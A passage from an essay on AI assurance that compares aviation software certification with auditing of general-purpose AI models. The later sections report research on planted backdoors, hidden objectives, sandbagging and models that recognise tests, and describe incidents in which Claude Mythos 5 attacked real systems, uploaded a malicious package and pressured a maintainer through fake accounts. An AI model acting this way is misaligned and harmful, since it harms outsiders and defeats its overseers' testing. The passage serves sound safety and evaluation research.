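|---|---|---|
| Data quality | The data are complete, correctly labelled and suited to the operating conditions | Internal |
| Training record | Engineers can trace each version of the model back to its raw data and training runs | Internal |
| Performance | The model meets its targets on independent data | Input-output |
| Generalisation | The model's error on new inputs stays within a stated bound | Input-output, sometimes with analysis of the model |
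| Robustness | Noise, small changes and abnormal conditions do not cause unacceptable errors | Input-output, sometimes with analysis of the model |
| Explainability | Engineers can justify the model's behaviour, and pilots can interpret its outputs | Mostly internal |
| Deployment | The model on the aircraft matches the trained model | Both |

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model may do in service than in tests. One standard version applies when each answer is simply right or wrong. If a model gets a share e of n independent test examples wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

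e + √(3 / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million examples. The margin is valid only if the examples resemble real use, and engineers cannot confirm that from the model's answers. If nobody collected images of snow-covered runways, a vision system could pass every test and still fail in snow. An engineer could discover that these images are missing by comparing the data with the list of operating conditions.

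Checks on the data can therefore expose weak tests and missing cases, as structural coverage analysis does, but they are less help in finding unintended functions. Suppose a trained network released the brake at 12.345678 metres, like the braking rule with its leftover branch. A careful review of the training data might find the cause if someone had added mislabelled examples at that distance, but it would find nothing wrong if the exception had arisen by accident during training.

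Explainability might help with such cases, but the available methods are limited. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced an answer, and methods that extract approximate rules from a network. When developers can't fully understand a model's logic, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

### Matching the deployed model to the trained one

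Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. The conversion can change the model's answers. Computers round numbers, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If developers store values as signed 8-bit integers to save memory, adding 1 to the largest value, 127, causes an overflow.

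Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to control these differences. The developers first write an exact description of the trained model, leaving out anything that matters only during training. They then calculate how far the deployed model may depart from the trained one. Suppose the requirement allows an error of 1 metre, and the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.8 metres. If the deployed model's answers are always within 0.2 metres of the trained model's, then

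largest deployed error ≤ 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 metre.

The simplest description gives only the mathematics. More detailed ones also specify the number format, then the order of every operation, then how the hardware carries out each one. At the most detailed level, the two models give identical answers, but this level takes the most work to reach.

Writing the description requires access to the model's structure and weights, but the final comparison uses only the model's inputs and outputs on the test data. It shows that the deployed model performs as the developers measured, and any flaw they failed to notice carries over too.

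### The European proposal and the joint standard

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to each area of aviation. EASA had planned to issue it during 2026, according to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, but had not done so by September.

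In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

The detailed methods will come largely from a joint standard that EUROCAE is writing with SAE International, an engineering standards body. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The committee missed that target, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, are due in June 2027.

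The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, and only models that do not change in service. Developers will not be able to use it for levels A and B, the two levels at which DO-178C requires more than statement coverage. EASA's own guidance also excludes these levels for now, and EASA will not assign a network a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

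Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for the higher levels. The statistics of rare failures suggest one reason for caution. Few assessors would start out confident that a network contains no dangerous faults, because even its developers expect it to be wrong sometimes. The developers would instead have to show that its errors are always small enough to be harmless, or that the rest of the aircraft will catch them.

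### The FAA's emphasis on the finished model

EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves the first applications. The FAA starts with individual projects and agrees with each applicant on the evidence in a document called an issue paper. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats learning AI as a subject for research.

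According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work in industry, the FAA is concerned that the joint standard puts more emphasis on the development process than on evaluating the deployed model. In meetings with companies, the FAA described six characteristics that applicants should write requirements for and then demonstrate.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Input-output |
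| Behaviour | What the model does with inputs inside and outside its operating conditions | Input-output |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | Input-output |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the model's output is | Input-output |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Input-output |
| Data completeness | The data cover the whole range of valid inputs | Internal |

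An assessor could measure the first five without knowing how the model works, though knowing the weights might make some of them easier to establish. The FAA's concern is reasonable because a good process does not guarantee a good model. If developers train twice on the same data from different random starting weights, they get two different networks, and one may be worse.

However, "unintended behaviour" in the list means only the model's output when an input is outside the operating conditions, which is narrower than the unintended functions DO-178C searches for. A distance of 12.345678 metres is well inside those conditions, so a brake release at that distance would count only as a loss of precision, and almost no test would detect it.

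In its roadmap, the FAA proposes that industry write a standard for black-box validation, but only for learned systems "where black-box strategy is adequate", and gives no date. It calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Innocuity means that anything the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effects. Engineers normally list the ways a component could fail and trace the consequences, but the FAA warns that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour. It suggests extensive stress testing of the model, followed by more tests of the system and the aircraft.

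### The cruise-level network

The FAA has agreed on what evidence is needed for at least one neural network. Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins chose a low-risk case so that the company and the FAA could concentrate on what evidence a network needs.

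Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and operating conditions, the source and preparation of its training data, the training procedure, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

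Only the test results in this package are input-output evidence. The rest concerns the network's design and training, which Collins described in some detail even though regulators normally require little internal evidence at this assurance level.

The case is also easier than most, because the original algorithm presumably gave the testers a correct answer for any input they chose. Developers of a vision system would not have that. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report the network's size or error rate, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests were.

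### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Engineers can prove some properties of a network for every input in a range, provided they have the weights. The five-neuron braking network shows how. For any given combination of active and inactive neurons, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula. Five neurons have 32 combinations, but only six can occur here, each for a different range of distances. In the range from 12,345,677 to 12,345,678, the formula is

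brake = 12,345,678 − x.

A solver that looks for a distance at which the brake should be on but the output is 0 will find 12,345,678 immediately.

The best-known use of this method concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses its advice from a very large table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that even a version of the horizontal table reduced about 180-fold exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table.

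In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the solver Reluplex and applied it to 45 early ACAS Xu networks, each with six inner layers of 50 neurons. They checked ten properties, such as whether a network could advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. The solver can rule out most of them without checking each one, but Christensen and colleagues note that the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the network. The ten properties are also far from a complete specification, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in other situations.

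A design called a safety net is meant to match the original table completely. The developers find every input for which the network gives the wrong advice and store the right advice in a small backup table. In flight, the system checks the backup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

In an earlier study, researchers divided part of the ACAS Xu input space, with both aircraft at constant speeds, into 304,000 boxes. They used formal tools to check that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box, and stored the table's entries wherever they could not confirm this. The networks and the table agreed in over 95% of cases. Christensen and colleagues instead checked every point on a fine grid, using simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. Networks with three to five inner layers of about 50 to 100 neurons reproduced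 at least 97% of the data, and the backup table corrected the rest. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice, and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

The proofs about boxes are internal evidence because they use the weights. The grid check is input-output evidence and amounts to the exhaustive input testing that DO-178C allows for simple, isolated components. It works because the original table gives the required answer at every grid point. The check does not show what the network does between those points, where an aircraft's true position will usually lie. The full-size tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

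### A runway-alignment network at level A

A camera-based function has no table of right answers to check against. Paul and colleagues explored this harder case in their FAA-sponsored report on the Overarching Properties, using a hypothetical level A system. After touchdown, the system estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A flight computer uses these estimates to steer.

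The network is real but tiny. Its input is an image reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and it has inner layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, with about 2,300 adjustable parameters in total. Its developers used 179,327 images for training and 26,396 for testing, all from a flight simulator showing one type of aircraft on one runway. The table compares the network's test error with that of networks trained on a single condition. The figures combine squared errors in position and angle, so they are useful only for comparison.

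| Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained only on the condition tested |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

The network trained on all conditions had four to six times as much error at night as in the other conditions. A network trained only on afternoon images did far worse at night, with an error of 68.9. These error measurements are input-output evidence, but an assessor needs the training record to know which conditions the developers left out.

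Paul and colleagues use internal evidence as well. They require the training data to include every known natural variation that could affect the output. They also keep the data for developing the network separate from the data for qualifying it, so that neither activity can influence the other. They say an input filter should reject images unlike those in the training data, but leave open how to define "unlike" for something as complex as an image.

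Because a single network could still misread an ordinary image, the design has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight computer must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check helps when the networks make different mistakes. But if they share training data, they may share weaknesses, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If darkness caused all three networks to estimate the aircraft's position as 3 metres too far left, they would agree and the computer would not announce a failure.

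The sample requirements call for the angle between the aircraft and the centreline but do not give a permitted error, so a tester could not say whether the night results were acceptable. The report leaves developers to supply the evidence for each step of its argument, and lists how to measure a network's failure probability as an open question. The existing test images would not settle that question. Even if they were independent and none had produced a dangerous error, they would rule out only a rate worse than about one in 8,800 images, or one in less than two and a half hours of operation at the one image per second used to collect the data.

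## Internal evidence in the evaluation of general-purpose AI models

Aviation regulators tell developers what evidence to provide, but developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, mostly decide for themselves what to test and what to show outsiders. Some of these developers now supplement behavioural tests with evidence from a model's training data and its activations, which are the values its neurons produce as it processes an input.

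### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors of the leading models had worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs. The paper distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Standard tests and hand-written attacks |
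| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those values |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, study of the model's internal workings, and searches for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results | Checks on data and methods, and better-targeted tests |

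Casper and colleagues' main argument resembles the one in FAQ 43. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues compare this kind of audit to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code.

Black-box auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a model would explain how to make a poison, but a filter blocks the answer. An auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or the filter, and so learns little about how the model would behave without the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw, much as Volkswagen tuned its engines for a known emissions test.

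The comparison with source code is imperfect, because an engineer can read line 5 of the braking rule but can't read a behaviour from a single weight. But an auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output, then move step by step towards a failure instead of trying inputs blindly. Further training can also bring out an ability that the model has but does not normally show. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

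*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what black-box access can do. It argues that auditors need at least this much access, because documents alone provide no concrete evidence about the system. Black-box tests work whatever is inside the model, and the paper considers their results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if a model detects a test and behaves differently. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than its emphasis suggests.

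### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this by training a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Of the four teams that then investigated, three had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

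The three teams with internal access found the objective, and the fourth did not. The successful teams used attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret. Only one team had black-box access, so differences in skill or luck could explain the result. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we cannot tell from the experiment which mattered more. The training data included documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit, which is more help than auditors could expect if a flaw arose by accident.

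Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all.

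The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. It ended each trial with ten guesses, and the trial counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Input-output | 58.0% |
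| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Input-output | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | Input-output | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | Input-output | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | Input-output | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | Internal | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second AI model to write varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. Three of the five internal tools used activations from just 50 generic prompts. The gap may therefore reflect the variety of the prompts as much as the kind of access.

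The internal tools' results depended on how the researchers trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models given the stronger training.

One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No internal tool helped the agent find it. But when another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 trials on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Sparse autoencoders did help the agent find a bias against AI regulation, raising its success from one trial in 16 to eight. Two of the input-output tools each raised it to 15.

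Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made better use of the clue. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than flaws that emerge during ordinary training, because short, narrow training tends to leave clear traces in the activations.

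Other audits give no simple ranking either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that black-box access was not enough for auditors to find models that deliberately underperform. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five fixed black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom the model favoured. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that three internal methods all helped an agent find planted racial biases, but that changing the model's activations made the agent worse at finding biases about age. Black-box audits in that study succeeded more often when the model tended to put its bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. This is a weakness of black-box auditing if the models that most need auditing are the least likely to put their biases into words.

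### Internal analyses before and after release

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, includes a review of training data and a chapter on the model's internals. Anthropic automatically monitored the model's activations for signs that it recognised, without saying so, that it was misbehaving or being tested.

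In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. According to the card, internal analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them, and that it often recognised tests without always saying so. An evaluator who relied on its written reasoning would therefore have underestimated how often it recognised a test. Anthropic also experimented with inhibiting the activations associated with recognising tests.

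Decisions that depended on these findings are harder to find. In the card's summary, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low but doesn't say what internal finding would have changed that rating. It restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners because of the model's capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Under DO-178C, by contrast, the developer must explain or fix any gap in coverage.

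Later events showed what the assessment had missed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

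Anthropic had said in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The new analysis combined several kinds of evidence:

- Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs of a real environment made it more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
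- They showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system.
- They examined activations, which "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.
- They reviewed training data and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning did appear during training, but did not become more common as training went on.

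The first two methods provided the clearest evidence. Both use only inputs and outputs, although they require detailed records and the ability to rerun the model. Anthropic acknowledged that its audit before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including an exercise with no permitted solution.

### The UK replay of a testing incident

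In a separate incident in July 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

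The model had described the people it attacked as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether this explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary written just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

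With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. An evaluator who had only asked questions would have judged the model much too favourably.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

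| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Test recognition can distort these attack rates in either direction. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more than it would in practice, which makes the figure for GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret. A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may attack less. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

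Two models with the same score may also have avoided an attack for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code, but in their reasoning, Opus 5.5 mainly cited the harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. If those were the actual reasons, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller.

Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full written reasoning, which is more access than ordinary users have. But this text may not reflect the computation that led to an action, and they acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify either the reasoning or the answers. They suspect that training favoured completing the task over respecting its limits, but they lacked the information about training needed to establish this.

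### How these methods differ from coverage

A coverage tool lists the code that the tests did not reach, but none of the auditing methods above produces an equivalent list. In *AuditBench*, the agent used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active during 50 prompts. Researchers could also list the inactive features, but the autoencoder's features do not cover everything the model can do. Neuron coverage does use a complete list of the model's neurons, but those neurons do not correspond to behaviours.

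Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. No measurement had exposed the omission, and Anthropic found it only after a model had attacked real systems.

Auditors also have no agreed standard for when they have looked hard enough. The agent in *AuditBench* stopped investigating after writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), which is a limit on effort. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a tool called optstop, which ends an evaluation when its estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a stopping rule, but it applies only to the tests someone has already chosen. Tests that never reached line 5 could still give a very precise estimate of how often the braking rule fails.

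### Access to internals under European law

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for a neural network's source code, but it does not cover the weights and training data, which are more informative.

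The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives regulators some access to both code and data. For systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, authorities can obtain the documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient. Under DO-178C, by contrast, scrutiny of the code is a routine part of the evidence from level C upwards.

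The Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and request access to them through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It does not require every developer to submit an analysis of activations before release. Under a code of practice published in 2025, developers of the most capable models should give evaluation teams adequate access, which may include activations where appropriate. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers who do not sign can show compliance with the Act by other means.

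## Does the precedent defeat implementation-independent assurance for AI?

A tester can put the same chemistry question to a neural network, a hand-written program or a person, and mark the answers in the same way. Most AI evaluations are like this, so they would still work if developers switched to a completely different kind of model. Assurance would also be implementation-independent if two systems with the same test record deserved the same confidence, however developers built them. Aviation doesn't rely on passed tests alone for its more critical software, which seems a good reason to doubt that such assurance exists.

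### Portable tests and portable confidence

Even if testers can run the same tests on any system, the same score may not justify the same confidence in every system. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* illustrates this. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and all 27 did. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests.

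| Failures in a million further tests | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 1 to 99 | 8 |
| 100 to 999 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 2,297 | 3 |
| 9,656 | 1 |

By the formula for failure-free testing, passing all 200 tests shows with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is at most about 1.5%, regardless of who wrote it or how. All 27 programs were within that limit, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But the tests could not distinguish the worst program from the six that never failed, because a program that bad had a 14% chance of passing all 200.

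Evidence from inside the programs could have told some of them apart. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory. This caused 607 failures. None of the students' compilers checked for this kind of mistake, but one that did would have found it without running any tests. Another programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. Coverage analysis would probably have missed that mistake, because the faulty line runs like any other.

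Four decades later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 programs, 48 passed a screen of 200 random tests. In a million further tests, these 48 averaged 387 failures each, compared with about 702 for the students' programs. Ron and colleagues could reuse the specification and test method for AI agents and new languages, but the students' failure rates did not carry over, so they had to run another million tests to learn how reliable the new programs were.

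### The argument from aviation

The case against portable confidence in AI has four steps:

1. At levels A to C, aviation regulators do not accept passed tests alone.
2. Their reason is general. Tests written from a specification cannot show that a system does nothing outside the specification.
3. AI models have weaker specifications than aircraft software, and more behaviour that no specification mentions.
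4. So equal test scores do not justify equal confidence in two AI systems.

These premises alone don't establish the conclusion. They suggest that passing tests is not enough, but that could be equally true of every system. To justify different confidence in two systems with the same score, an assessor needs other evidence that differs between them.

For the braking rule, suppose one programmer deletes the leftover lines and another leaves them in. Both programs pass the same six tests, but only the second has a gap in its coverage report. Such evidence can matter a great deal because, in Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, the confidence justified by a clean test record depends heavily on how sure the assessor already was that the program had no faults.

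### How far aviation rejects passed tests

Aviation requires no structural coverage for level D software, and it allows exhaustive input testing of simple, isolated components. The precedent therefore leaves room for something close to implementation-independent assurance where a failure would do little harm or where testers can try every input.

This exception is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. To claim the equivalent of level D, a developer has to know the worst thing the model could contribute to, but users choose the tasks and may connect the model to other software. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming,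 meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found no analysis of how critical the model's role was. Their own rough assessment suggested that it was highly critical, because "internal deployment" might include work on products such as Search and Android.

DeepMind's evidence was almost entirely behavioural tests. The reviewers objected that the company gave no argument that such tests are sufficient for a claim this serious. They added that no known method can demonstrate a failure probability of around 10⁻⁹ in conventional safety-critical systems by black-box testing alone.

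Regulators could still be wrong to insist on structural evidence, and experiments on coverage give them only modest support. The case for following their practice in AI evaluation depends on whether their reason for it also applies to AI.

### Whether the reason is general

One failed test can refute a claim about how a system always behaves, but passing tests cannot prove the claim unless they cover every case. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes this point about machine learning, and it is equally true of hand-written code.

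Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong a tester can be when some condition is rare in the tests and common in use. Suppose that two self-driving cars behave identically except in snow, where one always fails and the other never does. Let s be the probability that a test includes snow, u the probability of snow in actual use, L the difference in failure rate that snow makes, and m the number of tests. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the failure rate in use, for at least one of the two cars the average error will be at least

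u × L × (1 − s)^m / 4.

If one test in 100,000 includes snow, there is about a 90% chance that none of 10,000 tests will include it. For an owner who drives only in snow, u and L are both 1, and the average error is at least 23 percentage points.

A tester who thought of snow could add more snow to the tests. The result matters when nobody knows which condition to look for. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

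Srivastava also argues that access to a model's internals avoids the problem, but the comparison is unfair because only the evaluator with internal access gets samples from actual use. With those samples, a black-box evaluator could measure the failure rate directly from the outputs and, by the paper's formulas, would need fewer samples than the evaluator with internal access.

The more serious objection is that structural coverage, aviation's remedy, is a weak proxy for the absence of unintended functions and depends on how the programmer writes the code. Coverage analysis reveals the leftover exception in the original braking program but can miss it in the versions that use a lookup table or a neural network.

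This objection counts against coverage more than against the argument, which requires only some kind of internal evidence that can distinguish between systems. Engineers have such evidence for small networks, whose properties they can prove from the weights, but much less for large models. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, notes that black-box AI components hinder the structural assurance that engineers use for other parts of a system. If an assessor can learn nothing useful from the inside of two language models, equal scores may justify equal confidence in them after all, though that confidence should be low.

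### Whether AI models are less well specified

The requirements for an aircraft function specify its correct outputs. The developer of a language model can list some things the model must not do, but not everything it should do. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast between conventional conformance testing and tests of alignment, which check whether a model has the values its developers intend. Alignment tests have no fixed functional specification to check against, so two models may behave the same on every test in one setting and differently in another.

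Unintended functions also become harder to define. Nobody wrote a requirement for a chatbot to turn a recipe into a sonnet, but users may be glad that it can. DO-178C treats code without a requirement as extraneous. For a general-purpose model, innocuity is a more workable standard, because it permits behaviour that no requirement covers if it does no unacceptable harm.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) examines the instructions companies write for AI agents, such as system prompts. These documents often describe a task without defining success or specifying how to verify the output. Zietsman cites a companion study in which 37% of such documents fell below a threshold for structural quality, though the threshold comes from the same research programme's framework.

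Zietsman also says that DO-178C does not work for AI because a model may give different outputs for the same input. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random does this, but developers can make a network on an aircraft deterministic. The more basic obstacle is that nobody can trace the network's weights to requirements.

Other AI systems have precise specifications. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* mentions chess programs, and controllers that take physical quantities and return numerical commands. The ACAS Xu networks are meant to match their original table, and the braking network has the same requirement as the braking program. The claim about weak specifications therefore holds for general-purpose models but not for all AI.

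### A certificate based on sampling

Even if all the premises hold for a particular model, it might be enough for a regulator to know that the model fails rarely, without knowing what else it can do. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate on this basis in *Bounding the Black Box*. They point out that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers of high-risk systems to manage risk, but do not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify how to measure it.

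In the first stage of their procedure, a public authority fixes an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and an input domain, ε, which defines the variations the system must tolerate, such as sensor noise or different wording. Levy and Perl compare setting δ to setting a speed limit, since both involve accepting some harm in return for a benefit. In the second stage, the developer uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ.

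RoMA measures how stable a network's answer is around one input:

1. The tester takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies within the permitted domain.
2. The network classifies each copy, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, a standard transformation may make them fit.
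4. The fitted curve gives the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer will cross a chosen threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for a sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. Neither tool needs the network's weights, so the same procedure would work on any classifier that reports its confidence.

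Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency brake. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among three sources of trouble, weighting each by how often it occurs. They give no figures for the individual sources, so the ones below are invented.

| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Permitted failure rate while present | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
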